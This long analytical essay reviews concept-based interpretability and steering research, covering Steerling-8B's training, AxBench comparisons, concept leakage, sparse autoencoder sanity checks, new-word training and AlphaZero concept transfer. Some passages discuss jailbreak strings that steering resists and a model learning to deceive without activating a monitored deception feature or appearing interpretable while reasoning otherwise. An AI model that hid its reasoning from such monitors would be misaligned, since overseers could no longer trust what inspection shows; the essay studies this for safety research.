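The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low. Steered text expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted text, but its quality was much lower. Most of this difference comes from prompting, which raised quality by 0.48 from the unsteered level, perhaps because the description gave the model something to write about. Steering lowered quality by only 0.14.

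More seriously, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model's training, which never included injected concepts, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

Steerling's design makes this failure less surprising. The concept module uses one table of weights to detect concepts and a separate table of directions to write them into the output. Training on labels adjusted the first table to detect baseball in a text and the second to make words like "pitcher" more likely. It did not directly train the baseball detector to respond when somebody adds the baseball direction several layers earlier. A feature can therefore match its label both when the model reads and when it writes, and still not work as a control.

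In the second stage of training, Guide Labs added four short phases of practice at steering, which made up about 1% of the stage's 150 billion tokens. In these phases, they injected each concept at tokens that expressed it and added two losses. The first, −log k, falls as the module assigns a greater strength k to the injected concept. The second rewards the model for putting probability on words that are unusually common in passages about the concept.

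After this stage, the concept rating was 1.247, quality was 1.064 and their harmonic mean was 1.148. In a shorter experiment with 10 billion tokens, the harmonic mean rose from 1.020 to 1.088 without the practice phases and to 1.189 with them, so they accounted for about 60% of the improvement. The practice phases had almost no effect on the model's general abilities.

The final score of 1.148 is still slightly below what prompting achieved on the weaker checkpoint, and Madsen and colleagues' table of final results has no new figure for prompting. These scores are also harmonic means of average ratings, which can hide failures. Suppose half the responses expressed the concept fully but were gibberish, and the other half were fluent but ignored the concept. Every response would have failed, but both averages would be 1, and so would their harmonic mean. Calculating the harmonic mean for each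 response before averaging gives 0.963 for the final model.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and extracted directions

None of the main alternatives requires a model with built-in concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. The models had to include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three.

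| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

LoReFT and LoRA train a small number of extra parameters on examples of the concept. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts that express the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

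Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept better therefore won't necessarily steer the model better.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved on these results using SAE features matched to the tags that people give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels, which suggests that part of the improvement came from easier concepts. The researchers kept only the features that matched a tag best, so the result doesn't show that an operator could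 find a good feature for any given concept.

Their SAEs were not trained on human concepts, so better labels and selection alone can produce an improvement of this size. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at why prompts work better. They compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that asked for flattery, and found that the prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. Most steering methods add the same amount everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a small function to set the strength for each token from its activation,

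strength = α × ReLU(w·h + b),

and fitted it, along with the direction, to successful prompted responses. Their best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. The lead that prompting had in 2025 is therefore not a permanent limit on steering, but closing the gap didn't require built-in concepts.

### Directions from synthetic stories

Difference in means did badly on AxBench, but a more recent study obtained good results with it by generating much more data. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Language models used a short description of each pair to write 1,000 stories per concept, matched in setting, genre and language. The direction for each pair was the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories. The stories cost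 about $0.48 per pair. With 128 stories per concept, which would cost about six cents, two independently extracted directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

Scherbakov and colleagues scored steering using three ratings adapted from AxBench. At the best layer and strength for each model, the scores were 1.24 on Qwen3-8B, 1.27 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 on Gemma 2 9B. These aren't comparable with AxBench's own scores, because the team wrote prompts on each concept's theme, and a model can express helplessness more easily in a post about social mobility than in an answer to an unrelated question.

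They also steered against dangerous directions during jailbreaks, in which a string of odd characters induces a model to follow a harmful request. On Qwen3-8B, a measure of attack success fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same size reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the effect might come from disturbing the model in any direction. On Llama, the measure fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions had almost no effect. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase, which is some evidence that the steering was selective.

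Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a direction may also pick up nearby or correlated concepts. But the model needed no special training, and an operator can add another concept with a description and some stories. Adding a named concept to Steerling the way Guide Labs added the others would require labelling text and retraining the model.

### Whether human names help

I don't think these results show that human-named features steer better than the alternatives. In CB-SAE, they steer worse than the best unnamed features. In the one direct comparison for Steerling, prompting had the better overall score, and AlignSAE's swap test has no comparable alternative. Ranking Steerling's 1.148 against Scherbakov and colleagues' 1.24 or AxBench's 0.894 would be misleading, because the models, prompts and ratings all differ. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out that even within AxBench,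 the language model rater tends to favour longer answers.

A fairer test would use Steerling alone. Researchers could compare its built-in directions with difference-in-means directions extracted from its activations, and with prompts, for the same concepts. If the extracted directions worked as well as the built-in ones, the imposed match would not have improved control over the model.

There is better evidence that named features are easier to find. An operator who sees one of Steerling's labelled concepts contributing to a bad output can try to weaken that concept. To extract a direction, somebody first has to suspect the concept and supply examples. Named features help most when an operator needs to try many possible causes quickly, and least when the desired behaviour is clear enough to put in a prompt.

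Nguyen gives two other reasons to prefer built-in concepts to prompts: users can override a prompt with adversarial input, and a prompt doesn't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result. Users can't remove a steering direction through their input, but the input still affects the activations to which the direction is added, so steering isn't necessarily robust. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues that researchers should put less weight on whether steering works on clean prompts and more on whether it still works when the input changes, without reducing the model's abilities. AlignSAE's test with reworded questions measured whether the right slot was active, which is a much weaker requirement.

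## When a feature does not mean what its label says

An operator who weakens a feature labelled "sports" relies on the feature affecting the model's output, which Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness. The operator also relies on the label describing the feature correctly and completely, which they call semantic faithfulness. A feature can have either kind of faithfulness without the other.

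### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues turn this into five conditions that a model must meet before they call it inherently interpretable. Three of them concern causes:

- **Nativeness.** The features are part of the computation that produces the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attached to a finished model fails this condition, because the model runs without it.
- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a chosen tolerance.
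- **Validity.** The change is of a kind that the model met in training. Steerling-8B failed here at first, when about a third of the concepts tested never responded to steering.

The other two concern meaning:

- **Interpretation.** Each label accurately describes what its feature represents.
- **Coverage.** The features account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

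A feature with concept leakage fails the interpretation condition but can still meet the three causal conditions. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" feature that also carries information about gender.

### A sports feature that carries gender

Suppose a model screens job applications, and each unit of strength in its sports feature adds 2.0 to the score for "interview". Everything else favours "reject" by 1.5. In these invented numbers, playing a sport raises the feature's strength by 0.5, and being a man raises it by 0.3:

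| Applicant | Strength of "sports" | Contribution to "interview" | Lead over "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who plays football | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Woman who plays football | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Man who plays no sport | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Woman who plays no sport | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

Switching the feature off lowers the first man's score by 1.8 and the first woman's by 1.2, exactly as the breakdown predicts. Yet he gets an interview and she doesn't, though they differ only in gender. An auditor would conclude that sports decided who got the interview. If the model also had a gender feature, its contribution could be zero for all four applicants.

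Checking how well the feature detects sport wouldn't expose the problem either. If the auditor counts any strength above 0.5 as "plays a sport", the feature is right every time. The information about gender lies in how far each value is from 0.5.

### How leakage arises

Leakage arises because any useful information in a feature can lower the prediction loss, whatever the feature's name. In the example, a strength of 0.9 for someone who plays football gives a concept loss of 0.11, and a strength of 0.6 gives 0.51. Lowering the strength from 0.9 to 0.6 for women who play therefore raises their concept loss by 0.4. If the model is learning from past decisions that favoured men, the lower strength also improves its predictions. Training will make the change if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.4 times the weight on the concept loss.

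The penalty is much smaller in Steerling. Its concept loss has the same weight as its language loss but is averaged over 33,732 concepts, so the same distortion of one concept would add only about 0.00001 to the total loss. Even a tiny improvement in predicting text could outweigh that.

Researchers have known about leakage since at least 2021. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits work from that year, including a study by Mahinpei and colleagues, with showing that the part of the network that makes the prediction can exploit extra information in "soft" concepts, which have continuous values instead of yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early demonstration in which a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with labelled concepts for only two of the ten digits. For the other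 eight, both labels are "no", which doesn't show whether the digit is odd or even. If all digits are equally common and the two labelled digits are one odd and one even, a network given perfect labels can reach 60% accuracy by getting every image of those two digits right and guessing correctly on half of the rest. Any accuracy above that has to come from extra information in the soft values.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* separates two kinds of leak. In inter-concept leakage, a feature carries information about other concepts, as with sports and gender. In task leakage, it carries information about the answer itself:

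I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the feature, C the true concept label, Y the answer, and I the amount of information that one quantity gives about another.

### Remedies and tests

One remedy is to round each concept's strength to 0 or 1 before the prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses this design, called a hard concept bottleneck. Rounding gives both football players a strength of 1 and the other two applicants 0, which removes the information about gender in this example. It also removes the difference between a concept the network detects with high confidence and one it barely detects.

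Steerling keeps soft values and relies on teacher forcing. Whenever this method replaces the model's own estimates with the correct labels, training doesn't reward leakage. But Guide Labs had stopped using teacher forcing by the end of the second training stage, and didn't resume it while teaching the model to follow instructions.

Teacher forcing also does not prevent the model from learning associations in the training text. If most sports passages are about men, the sports direction may raise the score of "he" relative to "she" even when every label is correct.

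Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper tests for leakage using the concepts whose true labels are least correlated with the answer. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from those labels and another from the network's own feature values. If the feature values give better predictions, they must contain information the labels don't.

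*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network, so the labels contain no information about the image or the answer. The other replaces every feature value with the true label and checks whether accuracy drops, as it would if the network relied on anything else in those values. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly through its continuous values.

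None of Steerling's four interpretability metrics is a test of this kind. Replacing feature values with true labels would be the easiest test to add, since it needs no retraining and Guide Labs already made the same substitution during training.

### Overlap between known and discovered concepts

Guide Labs' other safeguard, the independence loss, discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones. It can't remove gender information from a sports feature, because it compares the known part as a whole with the discovered part and updates only the discovered concepts.

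It also didn't keep the two parts separate. It rose late in the main training run and peaked at about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The model had to fill in text with most of the tokens hidden, and it was getting fewer correct concepts through teacher forcing. They hadn't seen the effect in smaller models, and they let the run continue partly because they expected some of its problems to correct themselves.

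For the second stage, they added a penalty on overlap between the known concepts and the residual. This helped, but the improvement didn't last:

| After | Independence loss (lower is better) | Concept contribution | Match between labels and promoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Second stage | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| Instruction training | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

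The version that follows instructions has the most overlap, although the other two measures improved at each stage. Madsen and colleagues describe the last change in the loss as a decrease, which must be a slip, since they interpret it as more overlap. They don't know why the overlap increased, but one of their guesses is that concepts differ more between a user's message and the assistant's answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text.

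This also complicates their claim that models become more disentangled with scale. They extrapolated the independence loss from smaller models in two ways. A fit based only on computing power predicted 2.16 for Steerling, and they present the actual loss of 1.55 as better than expected. A fit based on model size and training data, which described the smaller models more accurately, predicted 0.62. Even after the repair, Steerling's loss was 2.5 times that prediction.

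Some of the increase may come from larger values rather than more overlap. The loss is built from covariances, which grow with the size of the values as well as with how closely they are related. If the known and discovered parts both doubled in size and their relationship stayed the same, the loss would rise 16-fold. Correlation adjusts for size, so measuring it would show how much of the rise comes from overlap.

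### Training a model to look interpretable

Steerling's training rewards it for matching labelled concepts. A post on the forum LessWrong about Guide Labs' announcement raises the more fundamental objection that this could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this training an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool that is supposed to inspect it. If developers penalise a model whenever its deception feature is active, for example, it may learn to deceive without activating the feature.

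Steerling's concept loss is less dangerous than that, because it penalises a feature for failing to match a text's labels and gives the model no reason to hide a particular thought. The comparison would fit better with Madsen and colleagues' suggestion for the future, to reward a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions.

The milder worry remains, though. The 32 layers before the concept module could supply the information the module uses to detect the labelled concepts while computing the next word in some other way.

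One reply is that Steerling uses its concepts to compute its output, whereas a model does not use an SAE attached to it. Because Steerling meets this nativeness condition, switching off a concept changes a word's score by a predictable amount. In the earlier "pitcher" example, removing the baseball concept lowers the score from 5.5 to 1.9.

But that result depends on what happens to the residual. Removing baseball changes the known part k from (1.8, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0). If the residual stays at its old value, (0.2, −0.2, 0.2), the score falls by 3.6. If the module recalculates the residual as the activation h minus k, the residual becomes (2.0, −0.2, 0.2), the two parts again add up to h, and the score is still 5.5. The concepts are on the path only in the sense that the module subtracts them from h and then adds them back, so deleting the whole module would not change any prediction as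 long as nobody intervenes.

Training gives the concepts a larger role than this suggests. Guide Labs used dropout, which randomly removes some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% afterwards. The model therefore had to be able to predict words partly from its concepts. The same pressure encourages leakage, because the known concepts can encode useful information that the residual can no longer carry reliably.

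Even if the residual were zero, the reply would cover only the last step. As in the loan example, earlier layers could let an applicant's gender influence the income feature. Switching that feature off would have the predicted effect, but income wouldn't be the real reason for the decision. The concept loss trains the earlier layers to make the concepts detectable, but it doesn't require them to reason with those concepts.

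The concepts do affect the output, so the objection is wrong if it means that they don't. But the model may not reason with them, and that version of the objection is still unanswered. There is no evidence that Steerling reasons with something else, though good scores on the module's own metrics can't rule that out, because those metrics all measure the last step.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

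People supply some of the meaning they find in a feature. In the studies that asked people to locate image features, participants were most confident about a model whose features they understood poorly. Researchers can check for this by explaining something that has no meaning and seeing how convincing the explanation is.

Méloux and colleagues take the title of their paper from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false positives in a brain with no activity.

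In interpretability, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random parameters. Méloux and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the language model BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer. The researchers then replaced BERT's parameters with random numbers, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. They calculated

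p = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / 101,

which is small only if the real network beats nearly all of the random ones. No layer of the real BERT passed.

A random network can do this because its input still contains the words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" come out as different lists of numbers after any number of random layers, and a probe can learn which is which. Probes for parts of speech gave a similar result, except that they did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks. In a third test, probes predicted the locations of places from the layers of a small model, Pythia-160M. The lists of numbers that the model assigns to the places' names before its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Only the final layers contained clearly more information about location than randomised layers would have passed on.

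This shows that being able to read a concept from a network is weak evidence that the network learned to compute it. It doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. Méloux and colleagues class overreading such evidence as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. They list it separately from statistical error, explanations that fit badly, and incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

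The same control would be useful for Steerling. A passage about baseball contains words like "pitcher" and "inning", so a detector trained on a randomised network might detect baseball too. How much Steerling's detectors outperform detectors trained on such a network would be more informative than their loss alone.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

SAEs are especially prone to this problem because people label their features after training, and SAEs that start from different random numbers find different features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features scattered through a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models,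 the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common, so an auditor looking for a rare one could easily miss it.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. In the version they emphasise, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones when a language model used a feature's description to predict when the feature was active (0.87 against 0.90) and when a single feature was used to detect a given concept (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

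These SAEs were much less random than the comparison suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still leaves a lot of room for learning, because it can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The descriptions are about when each feature is active, and the part of the SAE that determines this was also free to learn.

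The stricter versions are a better test. SAEs with completely random directions detected concepts as well as ordinary SAEs in one comparison (both scored 0.70), but their scores for changing facts fell to about 0.6. When the researchers instead froze the weights that determine what activates each feature, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time (guessing would be right half the time).

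So trained SAEs do learn something that random ones lack. The concept detection test is the worst at showing this because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will probably fit any given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, OpenAI reported a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues use it to illustrate confirmation bias. The neuron agreed reasonably well with human ratings on a standard collection of sentences, so the name had some basis. But that agreement doesn't show how the neuron responds to sarcasm or to a fond description of a terrible film. Hewitt and colleagues, who prefer new words, would call the neuron's concept "sentiment" with a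 subscript M for "machine".

They also suggest that if researchers had already found features that matched high-level human concepts of safety, the teams that make commercial models safe would presumably be using them.

A new name prevents a false inference, but an inspector still has to test the neuron on sarcastic reviews to learn what it does on them. Such checks matter even more for features like Steerling's, where the label comes before the feature. Nobody has to work out what the "baseball" feature represents, so nobody is likely to notice if it also represents something else. Inspectors could correct for this by hiding the labels, describing each feature from the passages that activate it, and comparing their descriptions with the labels.

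## What human concepts leave out, and what the constraint costs

Correct labels can only cover concepts that somebody has named. If a model also relies on concepts that people lack, even a perfect set of labels would leave out part of its reasoning, and the model might be less capable without those concepts. Some evidence suggests that models do have such concepts, but a fair test of what they would lose without them is harder to find.

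### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem. People want to tell machines what they mean by a good answer, and to understand what machines have learned. Existing words are unreliable for both purposes if human and machine concepts differ, so Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, or neologisms. Some would teach a human concept to a machine, and others would give people a name for a machine's concept.

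A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. People have no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table because they would hardly ever use it, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues think that exact accounts of a network's circuits tend to be too specific, and tests of its outward behaviour too general. They doubt that more detail alone would help. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map hasn't been enough to understand how the worm works.

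One objection is that existing language can describe any concept, given enough sentences. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are impractical. Someone without the word "house" would have to repeat the description every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". On this view, new words are convenient rather than necessary. Matching by name would also remain possible, since a developer could use a long description as a feature's label.

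### Words for length, variety and quality

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for it and use the word in prompts, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new embedding, until the preferred responses become more likely. The model therefore behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word, so this method can't reduce its general abilities.

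Researchers tested the method on Google's open model Gemma. When they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, none of Gemma's answers to the test questions was the right length. They then replaced the word "ensure" in the instruction with a new word, trained on answers that did and didn't have the requested length, and many more answers fell within the range.

The second experiment, on variety, had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9, with only one counted as correct. Random guessing would find it within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 tries succeeded only about 20% of the time, roughly the chance that the correct number was one of those two. Adding a word trained to make each response differ from earlier ones raised the success rate substantially.

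These experiments show that a new word can convey a familiar request when the usual words fail. They don't show that Gemma has concepts people lack, because length and variety are human concepts. A third experiment used a new word to learn from Gemma instead of to instruct it. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to answers that were "extremely not" good, although training had never included the word in the negative. For a request for a tiramisu recipe, the good version was effusive and the bad version was a refusal. People did learn something about Gemma's standards, but they could describe it in ordinary words.

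### Asking a model what its new words mean

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma 3 new words for seven simple concepts and then asked it what the words meant. Gemma had seen only examples of each concept, never a description, but when asked about the word for wrong answers, it described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

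A model's description of itself may be false, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far this moved Gemma's answers from its ordinary ones towards the training examples. For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so answers averaging 2 sentences would close 98% of the gap.

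| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a feature means to a model, but it also supports the objection that existing vocabulary is sufficient.

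When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced the median for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect machines in a way that people wouldn't expect.

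Some of the other synonyms may reflect the words that the new words started from rather than what they had come to mean. Each new word began with the embedding of either "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

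The best evidence for new words comes from a concept with no everyday name: answers that have a higher probability under a Gemini model than a reference answer does. A new word for this concept produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. For short answers, which people can easily name, the examples did better, by 92% to 74%. New words therefore seem most useful for concepts that existing words don't describe well.

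### Unfamiliar and untranslatable concepts

People may be able to understand a concept that is new to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that people couldn't understand even with effort, good explanations and translation. People could learn what a new word means if it named an unfamiliar concept, but not if it named an alien one.

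Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can succeed only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant. They call the conjecture that this condition holds the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about how an intelligence of a certain class behaves, given enough time and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form and leave defining the class to later work.

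They do suggest that, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, some minds may be able to explain any other mind of the same class. But simulating a network is much easier than understanding it. With enough paper, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

It is also hard to see how anyone could identify an alien concept. If people fail to learn a concept, the teaching may have been bad. Successful teaching is more informative, because it shows that the concept was only unfamiliar.

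### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because people have studied it for centuries and machines still play it far better. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that AlphaZero shares many concepts with people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

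1. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had considered, and looked for a direction in activation space that separated them.
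3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. AlphaZero taught an earlier version of itself using some positions that exemplified the concept, and the researchers tested the pupil on others.
4. They discarded concepts that they could reconstruct as well from the activations for human games as from those for AlphaZero's own games.

The second step finds the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of its entries' absolute values, for which

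v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. Minimising this sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. In practice the two sides must differ by some margin, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written.

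The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 remained. The pupil learned quickly from the remaining concepts. After fifty passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

The researchers had first compared the variety of activations in one late layer. Activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions, while those from human games spanned 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. But both this comparison and the novelty filter measure what happens in human games rather than what players understand. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game.

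### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, three or four each. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but don't say who got which scores. Each grandmaster first tried about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

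| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, although the fourth barely did. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and the paper calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula can't give one below about 0.3. The gain may still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

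The study also had no control group, and no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions. The researchers did use lessons on random positions as a comparison when AlphaZero taught its earlier self, and those lessons helped much less. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves.

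In a puzzle on one of the concepts the grandmasters had to learn, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in all four puzzles on this concept at first, and found it in two of four afterwards.

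Players already knew about provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen, but combining them for a long-term advantage was new. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. A list of human concepts might therefore include every idea in a plan but not the plan itself. The familiarity of these ideas also suggests that people could learn at least some of the concepts that only machines now use.

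The preprint also describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed the corresponding move after the lessons. Schut and colleagues think people give more weight to other priorities, such as getting the king to safety early. They also noticed that after the lessons, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

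### Learning from machines outside chess

The study offers an alternative to matching, which is to leave the machine's concepts unchanged and teach them to people. The machine would lose nothing, and people could learn something new. But Schut and colleagues taught some of the best players in the world, chosen partly because the concepts were likely to be just within their reach. Nobody knows whether an ordinary club player could learn them.

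Chess also made the teaching unusually easy. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists also have to explain their methods to colleagues, which the grandmasters didn't have to do. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. He hopes that other tools, perhaps including AI, could break these solutions into manageable pieces.

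Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because AlphaZero is so much stronger than people. An auditor can't make the same assumption about a model's decision, because the audit has to establish whether that decision is right. Teaching an auditor to predict the model's choices would help to reveal how it decides, but the auditor would still have to judge whether those choices were acceptable.

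### Human representation as a ceiling

Brian Cheung objects to matching on different grounds in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026), a post on the blog of MIT's Poggio Lab. Researchers who compare networks with the brain often treat similarity to the brain as a sign of progress. Cheung thinks this makes sense while machines are at or below human level, just as a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well. Beyond that level, he argues, forcing a system to process information exactly as people do would limit it to what people can do.

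His main example is AlphaGo's move 37, which he says a human player had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making. He would judge AI by whether it achieves goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries, rather than by whether its features resemble ours. He makes an exception for brain research, where a less capable model may be more useful if it works similarly to the brain.

Move 37 shows that a superhuman system can act in ways people don't expect, but not that human concepts would have prevented the move. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then went beyond them through further training. Cheung's argument also applies only to a system that has to work exactly as people do. A model with some human features and the freedom to form others needn't be limited to human performance.

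Judging outcomes alone also assumes that people can recognise a good outcome. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a successful theft and a safe diamond look the same on camera, which is why an inspector would want to look inside the predictor. Cheung's advice is therefore most convincing for results that people can check, such as a chess move or a cure, and least convincing for results that a capable system could fake.

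### Whose concepts

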